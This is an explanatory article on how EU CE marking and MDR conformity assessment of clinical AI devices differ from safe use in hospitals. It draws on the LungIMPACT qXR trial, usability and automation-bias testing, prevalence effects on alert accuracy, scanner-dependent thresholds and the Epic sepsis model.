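# From CE mark to bedside: why regulatory clearance of clinical AI does not ensure safe use by staff

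## Clinical AI, the CE mark and the people involved

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. In the European Union, most of it counts as a medical device, like a pacemaker, and the manufacturer must put a CE mark on it before selling it. With the mark, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the legal requirements, but a hospital still doesn't know how well the product will work on its own patients or whether its staff will notice when the product is wrong.

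qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, is a fairly typical example. A hospital sends it a chest X-ray, and the software checks the image for 29 kinds of abnormality, such as a nodule or fluid around the lung, and returns a copy with the suspicious areas marked and labelled. Five hospital trusts of England's National Health Service (NHS) used qXR in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial that ran from July 2023 to December 2024. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, published the results. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, interviewed hospital staff and company employees during the same trial and held focus groups with patients and carers. Between them the two studies make it unusually easy to see who decides what.

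### From the manufacturer to the patient

The manufacturer first defines the device's **intended purpose**, which covers the use, patients, users and setting the device is meant for. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the manufacturer states this purpose in the label, instructions for use, sales material and clinical evaluation. Software counts as a medical device, and so falls under the MDR, if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. An **AI medical device** is software of this kind that uses AI.

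Such statements can be quite specific. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Annalise Enterprise CXR*, an entry in the college's register of AI products, describes a competitor of qXR intended for clinicians who interpret chest X-rays of patients aged 16 and over as part of their normal work. The software accepts images taken from the front or back, with an optional side view. The college's *qXR* entry is less specific, describing software that supports a radiologist "or other licensed medical practitioner" in making decisions on all chest X-rays that meet certain criteria.

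The manufacturer of a device like qXR needs a certificate from a **notified body**, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess riskier devices. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and its documents on the device, issues a certificate for at most five years, and audits the manufacturer at least once a year. Once it has the certificate, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the **CE mark**, which is its own statement that the product meets EU requirements. No ministry or EU agency approves the product, though people talk as if one did. The register entry for qXR, for example, calls it an "approved" device, which overstates what the mark means.

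The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, calls the hospital a **deployer**, meaning whoever uses an AI system under its own authority. In England, regional imaging networks often buy the tools for their hospitals. NHS England set up a £21 million fund for diagnostic AI in 2023, and *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it supported chest AI in 12 networks covering 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts. *AI chest X-ray tool made available to radiologists* (Hughes, 2024) reports that six networks chose the Annalise tool by tender, a single purchasing decision that made it available to radiologists at more than 40 trusts.

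After the purchase, somebody still has to decide which X-rays go through the software, who sees the output, and whether a flagged image moves up the queue. A CE mark doesn't settle these questions, because the MDR leaves the organisation and delivery of care to national law. It also doesn't show that the product is worth having. Stavropoulou and colleagues recount that NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, found too little evidence to justify routine use of CE-marked AI software for chest X-rays requested by family doctors.

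NICE's *Information about the technologies* states that the professional who reviews the X-ray with the software makes the final reporting decision. In LungIMPACT, which used Qure.ai's software, staff learned in training that they remained responsible for the accuracy and completeness of every report. The AI result and the human report differed on 28,261 of 93,326 X-rays (30%). Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing to act on in 21,511, so most of the disagreements had no consequence for the patient.

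Some of the disagreements between qXR and the human readers may have mattered a good deal. Of the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer during the study, 53 had an X-ray that qXR had marked as abnormal and the human reader had reported as normal. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, against 38 days where both had called the image abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues rightly caution that the software may have marked something other than the tumour, and they knew of only a few cases in which the reader had definitely made an error. Another 22 cancers had an abnormal report from the reader but a normal qXR result.

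Of the people involved, patients have the least say. Those in LungIMPACT were not asked for individual consent. Notices in the X-ray departments explained the study and how to opt out, and one person opted out. In the focus groups with 14 patients and carers, one man asked about the AI, "So when it makes a mistake, how will you know it's made a mistake?"

### Risk classes

The MDR sorts devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Rule 11, in an annex to the regulation, classifies software by how bad the consequences of a decision could be.

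| Class | Software that belongs there under Rule 11 |
|---|---|
| I | Anything that the other rows do not cover |
| IIa | Software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment, or that monitors bodily processes |
| IIb | The same, where a decision could lead to serious deterioration of health or to surgery, or where a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger |
| III | Software that informs decisions which could lead to death or irreversible deterioration |

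A manufacturer can normally declare conformity for class I software without a notified body, but needs one for class IIa and above. The rules for software were less strict before the MDR began to apply in May 2021, and Servy, Braithwaite and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges* that Rule 11 has often pushed products into a higher class. Older marks therefore need to be interpreted with care. NICE's *Regulatory information* lists three lung-imaging programs in three different classes. All three obtained their marks before May 2021, and only Veye Chest, in class IIb, did so under the new regulation. Records can also conflict for a single product. NICE's list of chest X-ray software has qXR in class IIa, while the trial paper and the college's register have it in IIb. Different versions or certificates may explain this, but a buyer would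 have to ask.

A device's class depends on its intended purpose, so a more accurate product does not earn a higher one. The class is also a poor guide to how much work is left for the human. Annalise is in class IIb and assists a clinician who reads every image. ChestLink, from the company Oxipit, also received a class IIb certificate. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* describes its purpose as picking out normal chest X-rays and writing the reports on them with no radiologist involved. A department that switched from one product to the other would change its whole safety arrangement while staying within the same class.

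### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the US, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes the decision itself. On its most common route for AI devices, called 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A company that wants to sell in both the US and the EU has to go through both systems. Median Technologies did so with software that assesses lung nodules on CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images). It obtained FDA clearance in February 2026 and a class IIb certificate from the French notified body GMED some months later, as reported in HLTH's *Median Technologies’ eyonis® LCS Receives CE Marking Following FDA Clearance* (2026).

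An FDA clearance also comes with a stated use. For ChestView US, another chest X-ray aid, the FDA entry reproduced by Innolitics names radiologists and emergency physicians as the users and lists the few findings the software can mark.

The UK has left the EU and has its own device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Its hospitals still use CE-marked products, so a trial in five English trusts can provide evidence about a European mark. Where the difference between these systems does not matter, "clearance" means any regulatory permission to market a device.

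### A cleared product and safe use

Under Article 5 of the MDR, a device may go on the market only if it complies with the regulation when properly installed, maintained and used "in accordance with its intended purpose". The same condition on use appears in the regulation's definitions of clinical evidence, clinical performance and the weighing of benefit against risk. Clearance therefore covers a product used for its intended purpose, while safe use also depends on the person using it, the patient and the workplace. Problems with any of these can make use unsafe even if the product hasn't changed since the notified body assessed it.

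Some of the ways a CE-marked tool can be used unsafely are obvious. If a hospital runs a 14-year-old's X-ray through Annalise, the certificate is still valid but has no bearing on the result. Other ways are harder to spot. Stavropoulou and colleagues found that radiographers tended to go along with an AI flag even when they suspected a false alarm, because they would have to answer for a missed cancer. That caution comes from the rules on professional accountability, and testing the software on stored images could not have revealed it.

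LungIMPACT shows how the workplace can limit the benefit of clinical AI. On randomly chosen days, qXR sent an alert so that staff could read suspicious X-rays first; on the other days, staff had the same AI markings but no alert. The median time to a report was 34 hours with alerts and 47 without. But the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with alerts and 46 without, a difference well within chance, and the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next", the principal investigator, Nick Woznitza, told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. There were not enough CT appointments and clinic slots for a faster report to make any difference.

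This finding concerns benefit, and the trial did not show that the alerts harmed anyone. The trial also compared alerts with no alerts, so it cannot show whether having the AI is better than not having it. But the same mechanism applies to safety. If a correct warning can have no effect because the CT list is full, the consequences of a wrong one will also depend on who is on duty and how much time they have.

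The MDR covers some of what happens once a device is in use in a hospital. It counts a user's error as an incident when the device's design contributed to it, and it requires manufacturers to keep collecting experience from devices in use. However, most of its duties fall on manufacturers, who do not run the departments where the devices are used.

### Tools without clearance

A doctor who types a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT is using AI in clinical work, but general-purpose ChatGPT is not an AI medical device. The law classifies a product by what its manufacturer intends it for, regardless of how well it would do on a medical exam, and a company that offers a general assistant has claimed no medical purpose for it. Sales material forms part of the intended purpose, so a company that promoted the same model for diagnosing pneumonia would be selling a medical device and would need a CE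 mark. Without a CE mark, no notified body has examined the tool for clinical use, and a hospital has no stated purpose against which to judge whether a particular use is right or wrong.

Use of such tools is common. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey across 21 countries in which 76.2% of healthcare professionals had used ChatGPT. It also cites American Medical Association figures showing that the share of US physicians using AI in practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026. The first figure covers anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, and the second includes administrative work such as drafting letters, so neither measures how many doctors rely on a chatbot for diagnosis. Hospitals call use without their permission "shadow AI" and, by its nature, know little about it.

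A third group, between the cleared devices and the chatbots, consists of devices that EU hospitals may build and use on their own patients without a CE mark. Servy and colleagues count language models that a hospital runs on its own computers among the tools that can qualify for this exemption. The exemption applies only if the hospital meets the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, works under a quality management system, publishes a declaration about the device, and justifies in writing why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

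### How far adoption has gone

Radiology has the most products. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence for 173 that were commercially available. For healthcare as a whole, the best recent figures come from a survey by the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO), with data from June 2024 to March 2025. In the EU, 74% of member states reported using AI in diagnostics, according to *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, a summary from the United Nations' regional information centre (UNRIC). The survey counted countries, so one with a single pilot hospital may count as much as one with AI in every radiology department. The figure is therefore decent evidence that the technology has spread across the EU, but only a weak indication of how many patients it reaches.

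Governance has moved more slowly than adoption. Nearly two thirds of the 53 countries in WHO's wider European region already use AI in diagnostics, but only 8% have an AI strategy specifically for health, according to a WHO speech that UNRIC published as *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*. Europe's science and medical academies issued a joint report, EASAC's *AI in European Healthcare*, on 30 September 2026. André Knottnerus, who co-chaired its working group, warned that AI is entering practice "faster than many health systems can independently evaluate, govern and monitor".

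## What conformity assessment examines and what it leaves out

Before putting the CE mark on an AI medical device, a manufacturer must take it through **conformity assessment**, the procedure for establishing whether it meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer writes a large file about the device, and a notified body reviews the file if the device is in class IIa or above. The notified body audits the manufacturer but not the hospitals that will buy the device, which explains much of what the assessment leaves out.

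### Class, file and risks

The manufacturer first determines the device's class under Rule 11 (reproduced by Lexaris). According to the Finnish regulator Fimea, software that controls another device takes that device's class. If several rules apply to a product, the strictest one is used. Manufacturers still need help with borderline cases, and the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced revised guidance on them.

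The manufacturer next compiles the technical documentation, whose contents Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026) list in *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*. It describes the device and its intended purpose, includes the labels and instructions for use, and explains the design and manufacturing. The manufacturer must also show that the device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and provide the risk analysis and test results, including clinical data. The file also contains a plan for **post-market surveillance**, the collection of data on the device's safety and performance once it is on the market.

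Under the risk management rules in Annex I of the MDR, the manufacturer must list the known and foreseeable hazards and estimate the risks from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It must then address those risks in a fixed order of priority, first through safer design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and last through warnings and training. For the 14-year-old's X-ray that somebody runs through Annalise, the manufacturer could make the software reject the image or show an alert, or it could add a warning to the instructions. Rejection comes first in the legal order and is the only one of the three that works when the user isn't paying attention.

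### Clinical evaluation

The clinical evaluation is the part of the file that deals with whether the device works. For software, the main guidance comes from a committee of the member states' representatives. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) is not legally binding, but notified bodies have to take such guidance into account. It divides the evidence into answers to three questions:

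1. Is the output validly linked to the disease or condition? The guidance calls this valid clinical association, and a manufacturer can often establish it from published literature.
2. Does the software compute the output accurately and reliably from the input? This is technical performance, which the manufacturer can test on stored patient data.
3. Does the output help in the intended setting, with the intended patients and users? This is clinical performance.

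One of the group's worked examples is software that finds aortic aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's main artery, on CT scans. Doctors already know what a normal aorta looks like, so a literature review is enough to establish the clinical association. The manufacturer then tests whether the software measures correctly. For clinical performance, the group accepts these two results plus a usability assessment. The manufacturer can add an analysis of old scans if it has them, and a study of new patients if the old scans aren't varied enough. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that radiologists find more aneurysms with the software, or that fewer patients die of them.

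The group thinks a prospective study, which follows patients forward in time, "may be required" when software predicts a patient's future or affects treatment decisions. Another of its examples is a sleep app that predicts whether CPAP, a breathing treatment for sleep apnoea, will succeed. The group concedes that the literature has not established the link behind this prediction, yet the study it suggests uses existing data. Only class III software normally needs a clinical investigation, a study on people designed to assess the device, and the regulation allows exceptions even for that class.

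This reflects the group's view that the benefit of software may lie in "providing accurate medical information on patients", while the outcome depends on the tests and treatments that follow. That seems right for a program that measures the width of an artery, but it is less convincing for one that mainly affects which images a busy doctor looks at twice.

Under the guidance on clinical performance, the manufacturer should test the software for its intended uses, on the target population, in the intended environment and with every intended group of users. It should also consider validating each new release, and record its reasons if it decides not to. These tests cover only a sample of the users and settings that the manufacturer has described.

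### User error and usability tests

Section 5 of Annex I requires the manufacturer to reduce, as far as possible, the risks of user error that come from the device's ergonomics and the environment in which people will use it. The manufacturer must also "give consideration to" the knowledge, experience, training and working environment of the intended users. "As far as possible" doesn't require measures that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For example, an emergency department tool doesn't need an extra confirmation step if the delay would do more harm than the step would prevent.

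This section clearly covers misleading displays. It is less clear how much the manufacturer must do about a user who understands the display but believes a wrong result, a problem the section does not mention.

Manufacturers usually meet the requirement through usability engineering, which has an international standard, IEC 62366-1. They describe the users and their tasks, work out which mistakes could hurt a patient, and improve the interface to prevent those mistakes. Finally, they watch representative users carry out the critical tasks on the finished product. *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), written by specialists from firms including Siemens, Philips and Stryker, adapts this process to AI and explains step by step how to find and reduce AI-specific risks of use.

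The final usability test typically has 15 participants from each user group, which is enough to find most common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If a design flaw affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of the 15 will encounter it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If it affects one user in a hundred, the chance is only 14%. Even if all 15 complete a task correctly, the manufacturer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 18% of users would get it wrong. The test is useful for improving a screen layout, but it provides very little evidence about safety in a busy department.

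**Automation bias**, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, is even harder to measure this way, because participants can accept a wrong output only if the test contains one. If the software errs in 5% of cases and each of the 15 participants reads 20 realistic cases, each will see one error on average. The whole test then yields about 15 observations, all from people who know they are being watched. The manufacturer can plant more errors, but participants may then become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work.

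In the US, the FDA has moved towards testing the user and the software together. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, its guidance on AI devices emphasises whether users interpret the outputs correctly and how the human and the AI perform as a team. For example, a company that makes software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, should assess whether clinicians understand what triggered an alert.

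European manufacturers have less guidance to follow. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 studies, reports that there are no harmonised standards for AI medical devices. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Most of the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance doesn't mention AI, and some companies use FDA documents to navigate the European process.

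### The Dresden framework

In March 2026, Rebecca Mathias and colleagues in Dresden tried to fill part of this gap with a practical guide for manufacturers and evaluators, published in NEJM AI and summarised in TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026). They compared existing usability and safety standards with research on AI in healthcare, consulted experts, and concluded that the requirements for approval only partly address several risks in how people use AI. Users may misread an opaque output, trust the device too much or too little, or adopt its errors uncritically. They may lose skills of their own (**deskilling**), suffer stress from the technology, or start using the device outside its intended purpose. They may also make mistakes when the system changes or has several operating modes.

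The guide makes seven recommendations, which cover the following ground:

- Define who the users are, where they will use the device, and which tasks belong to the human and which to the system.
- Present results in a form that is easy to understand.
- Fit the device into existing clinical workflows.
- Provide training where users need it.
- Provide a safe fallback for system failures.
- After the device goes on sale, watch how people use it, including misuse and overreliance, and correct problems.
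- Tell users about changes to the system so that they can adapt how they work.

Most of these recommendations would be familiar to a usability engineer. The guide is useful mainly because manufacturers can include them in documents they already have to write, so evaluators could start asking about overreliance without waiting for a new law. But the researchers had not yet piloted the guide on actual devices when they published it, so it is not yet known whether following it reduces errors.

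The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists **human oversight** among the concepts that apply throughout a device's life. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, check, override or stop an AI system in use.

### Review and certificate

The notified body checks whether the file supports the manufacturer's claims. For the clinical evaluation, reviewers look at the intended use, the literature search, any clinical investigation, and any comparison with an equivalent device. If the manufacturer did no clinical investigation, they examine its reasons. People who took no part in the assessment then make the final decision. They also decide whether the post-market surveillance plan is adequate, and can attach conditions to the certificate.

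Once the certificate is in force, the manufacturer has to submit planned changes to the device's design or intended use for approval. The notified body can also carry out unannounced audits. This oversight gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep their files in order and makes the CE mark more than a formality.

The notified body works from the manufacturer's account of the product. For most products in classes IIa and IIb, Article 52 of the MDR lets it assess the technical documentation of representative devices instead of reading every file in full. It sends its report to the manufacturer. Antonissen and colleagues point out that the clinical evidence behind a radiology product's certificate is not public, so peer-reviewed papers are often the only evidence a buyer can see.

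### What normally goes untested

Nobody normally tests the device on the buyer's own patients before certification. The manufacturer tests it on a sample of the target population, and the coordination group's guidance allows data from outside the EU if the manufacturer justifies their relevance. Accuracy can vary between hospitals for reasons the manufacturer cannot fully anticipate in its file.

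Conformity assessment also does not test the local workflow. No assessment of qXR could have revealed the shortage of CT appointments that delayed patients in LungIMPACT. The manufacturer must consider the training of its intended users, but nobody checks whether the doctor on duty at night resembles those users.

The joint accuracy of clinician and device is perhaps the most important omission, since it cannot be worked out from the accuracy of each alone. Imagine 100 patients with cancer. The software on its own would find 90 of the cancers and the radiologist on her own would find 80, so the two must agree on at least 70. If she reports everything that either of them has spotted, she will find between 90 and 100. If she drops her own findings whenever the software disagrees, and also ignores whatever she hadn't seen herself, she will find between 70 and 80. The same certified product can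 therefore leave her better or worse off than she was without it, depending on how she uses it. (False alarms complicate the picture further, because reporting everything also means reporting more of those.)

Some manufacturers test the joint accuracy of clinician and software. The coordination group wants evidence for each benefit a manufacturer claims, so a company that claims its software helps radiologists read scans better should have to demonstrate it, but a company that claims only to detect nodules can avoid testing whether radiologists read better with the software.

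### Older software still on sale

Some AI products have reached the European market without any outside assessment. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 CE-marked radiology AI products in 2020, when the directive that preceded the MDR still applied, and found that 32 were in class I, which allowed their manufacturers to certify them without a notified body. Similar products were sometimes in different classes, so a hospital choosing between two chest X-ray tools could find that a notified body had assessed only one of them.

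Most such software would need assessment by a notified body under the MDR, but Regulation (EU) 2023/607, which amended the MDR, gives manufacturers of previously self-certified products until the end of 2028 to comply. To qualify, a manufacturer must have declared conformity before 26 May 2021 and applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024, and it may not significantly change the product's design or intended purpose during the transition. This last condition has the side effect of discouraging large improvements to older software.

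The transition from the old directive still mattered at the start of 2025. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 CE-marked products for lung nodules that were available that January. Six still relied on the directive, two of them in class I. A hospital can find out which law applies to a product by asking for its certificate or declaration of conformity.

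### Published evidence on CE-marked products

Since buyers can't read the technical files, researchers have counted the published papers. Van Leeuwen and colleagues did this first, and Antonissen and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, repeated the count with data up to March 2023. Both teams sorted the papers on a six-level scale. Levels 1 and 2 cover technical feasibility and the accuracy of the software alone. Level 3 covers the software's effect on diagnosis, for instance by comparing radiologists working with and without it. Levels 4, 5 and 6 cover treatment decisions, patient outcomes and costs to society.

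| | 2020 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| CE-marked products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence at level 3 or higher | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |

(The last two rows compare the 237 papers in the first survey with the 421 that the second one added.)

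The progress is clear but mostly in the number of papers. The small declines in independent and prospective work could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the share of papers at level 3 or above barely changed, from 22% to 24%. About seven in ten products had no published evidence that they changed a diagnosis or anything that follows from it.

Of the 85 products that appear in both surveys, 39% had a peer-reviewed paper in 2020 and 81% had one by 2023. Many products were therefore already on sale when their first paper was published, and hospitals that bought early often did so before any peer-reviewed paper was available.

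In a 2026 study, Antonissen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for six of the 16 lung nodule software products they examined. They found 60 papers on the other ten, of which 42 assessed the software's accuracy and 15 its effect on the radiologist's diagnosis. Four papers tested the software prospectively, and none measured patient outcomes. None of the products could detect cystic nodules or nodules inside the airways, although two of the four sets of recommendations in the study cover both types. Meanwhile, Germany's 2024 rules on lung cancer screening require computer-assisted detection and volume measurement for every screening scan.

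A manufacturer with no published papers may still have evidence, because the notified body may have seen unpublished studies. The 2023 figures are also now old. Two large studies of breast screening, MASAI and PRAIM, have since appeared, which Antonissen and colleagues describe as high-level evidence from real use, and chest imaging has LungIMPACT. For most other kinds of product, a buyer can still expect to find little beyond accuracy studies.

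### The US figures and Europe

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed every AI device that the US FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, although their table classes four of these trials as retrospective. Twelve devices had results in the trial registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main endpoint was something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was accuracy or another indirect measure.

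The title is a little too strong. The researchers found the trials through registry numbers in FDA summaries, some of which they couldn't read in full, and ran an automated PubMed search for outcome studies. They did not look systematically for unregistered studies. They could easily have missed a trial that began after clearance, or one that took place in Europe under another registry. The true number of devices with outcome evidence is probably higher than three, but it would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion.

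Other US reviews report similar findings. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices from 1995 to 2023. It found study details for 368 of them, and these included six randomised trials. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of devices reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to an earlier product.

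The US figures are relevant to Europe because the markets overlap. In 2020, 51 of the 100 CE-marked products that van Leeuwen and colleagues surveyed also had FDA clearance. If nobody has published an outcome trial of a product, hospitals in both markets lack that evidence. But the US figures don't measure how well notified bodies do their job. Most American devices go through 510(k), where similarity to an older device can be enough, whereas the MDR requires a clinical evaluation. The 2.5% of US devices with a registered trial also can't be compared directly with the 66% of European products with a paper, because the European survey includes retrospective accuracy papers, which would not count as registered trials.

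### How much testing to demand

Manufacturers can answer some of this criticism by pointing out that a test before sale can't cover every hospital, and that requiring an outcome trial for each product would delay useful ones or keep them from patients altogether. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that accuracy may be sufficient for software that takes over a measurement from the radiologist, and that further studies could merely raise the price. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want much more testing, acknowledge that the software version in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends.

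Stricter rules can also reduce the number of new products. Antonissen and colleagues counted 44 new CE-marked radiology products in 2020, 24 in 2021 and four in 2022. They think the MDR was probably one cause, along with investors losing interest in a crowded market, but they can't separate the two effects with their data.

An outcome trial might even lead regulators to the wrong conclusion about the software. If they had required LungIMPACT to show faster cancer diagnosis, qXR would have failed because of a shortage of CT appointments. Regulators would do better to match the evidence they require to the risk, as the European CORE-MD project has tried to do with a scoring system, and to leave some of the evidence-gathering until after the software is sold. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on diverse stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the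 time of clearance, and outcome trials with at least 2,000 afterwards. That would be a heavy burden for a program that measures arteries, but reasonable for software that sets the order in which a doctor sees patients.

The reply is much weaker for the joint accuracy of clinician and device, because a manufacturer can test that without new patients or years of follow-up. It can ask clinicians to read the same stored cases with and without the device, include some cases where the device is wrong, and count how often the clinicians follow it. The results would give a hospital at least a rough idea of what happens when the software makes a mistake.

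## Why a cleared device can perform differently in a particular hospital

The accuracy a hospital gets from a device can differ from the manufacturer's figures for several reasons, starting with the patients.

### How common the disease is

Two figures usually describe a device's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the device leaves alone. A clinician looking at an alert needs something else, the probability that this patient has the disease. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on the prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the patients who go through the device:

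positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a device has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 9 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 1 |
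| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| All alerts | 180 | 108 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | 8% |

A clinician who doesn't know that the share of correct alerts depends on how common the disease is will probably take "90% accurate" to mean that nine alerts in ten are right, and may order scans or start treatment on that basis. At 1% prevalence, she would see 11 false alarms for every correct alert, and after a few weeks she may decide that the software is broken and start ignoring it. She would then overlook the patients it correctly flags, who make up nine in ten of those with the disease.

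*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in real hospitals. The study tested hChestXR, which has a CE mark under the MDR, on 940 adults at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. Fluid around the lung was visible in 4% of patients at one hospital and 33% at another, and the share of alerts for it that were correct ranged from 14% to 89%.

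Prevalence explains only part of that range. If the software had performed at its overall average everywhere (84% sensitivity and 87% specificity), the share of correct alerts would have run from about 22% to 76%. The rest reflects differences in accuracy, with sensitivity ranging from 69% to 91% across hospitals. A large pool of fluid is easier to see than a small one, so the same software can be more sensitive at a hospital whose patients arrive later in their illness. Portable X-ray units and different image processing may also have contributed, but Basar and colleagues could not separate these causes. They treat the comparison between hospitals as exploratory, which is sensible because the hospital with the lowest prevalence had only 13 patients with fluid. Everyone in the study also had a CT scan, so an ordinary X-ray department would probably see less disease and a lower share of correct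 alerts.

### Scanners and thresholds

Many devices calculate a score and raise an alert when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The right setting depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If an alert only moves an image up the reading queue, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but if it brings a healthy woman back for further tests, she has an unnecessary clinic visit and some worry.

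The same threshold can also flag different proportions of examinations on different machines. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a CE-marked program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The program gives each examination a score of up to 100. They set the threshold at 23, which best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all the images. At that threshold, the program flagged 23.5% of examinations from Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE machines and only 5.0% from Philips machines.

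Radiologists found slightly more cancers per thousand women screened on Philips machines than on Siemens or GE machines. The AI would have left 12 of the 33 Philips cancers unflagged, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE. Setting a separate threshold for each machine reduced the total number of flags by almost a third, but 8 of the Philips cancers still went unflagged. An executive at iCAD, the AI's manufacturer, told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may well be why it missed more cancers on Philips images.

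These numbers probably overstate the danger. In the simulation the AI decided alone, but iCAD intends it to be used alongside a human reader, who would catch some of what it missed. On the other hand, Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images they tested them on, which makes the results look better than they would on new images. The scores could also mislead radiologists. The median score for cancers that radiologists had found was 75 on Siemens machines and 28 on Philips machines. A radiologist used to seeing cancers score in the seventies at one site could easily dismiss a 28 at another.

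Some products handle differences between scanners better. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* covers a different mammography program, whose sensitivity stayed between 76.9% and 79.9% in a UK region with Hologic, GE and Siemens scanners. A buyer should therefore ask which machines the manufacturer tested, but the model name alone is not enough. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, which covered 498 UK systems, found a range of image-processing versions, settings and dose levels, though it did not measure how much these differences affect AI.

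### The Epic sepsis model

Software that works from patient records has similar problems, because hospitals record and treat the same illness differently. The best-known example is a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, whose records software is in more than half of US hospitals. The model calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The FDA had not cleared it, so its failure is not evidence against clearance, but the causes apply equally to cleared devices.

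Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them (7%). The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only about 12% of those alerts were correct. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

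Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. AUC, the usual summary measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

Epic and a University of Michigan team measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis prediction tool differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after that moment. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed on definitions. That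 seems generous, because even an accurate sepsis warning is of little use after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 when other hospitals later tested it. The model did slightly worse than chance in some places and about as well as Epic had said in others.

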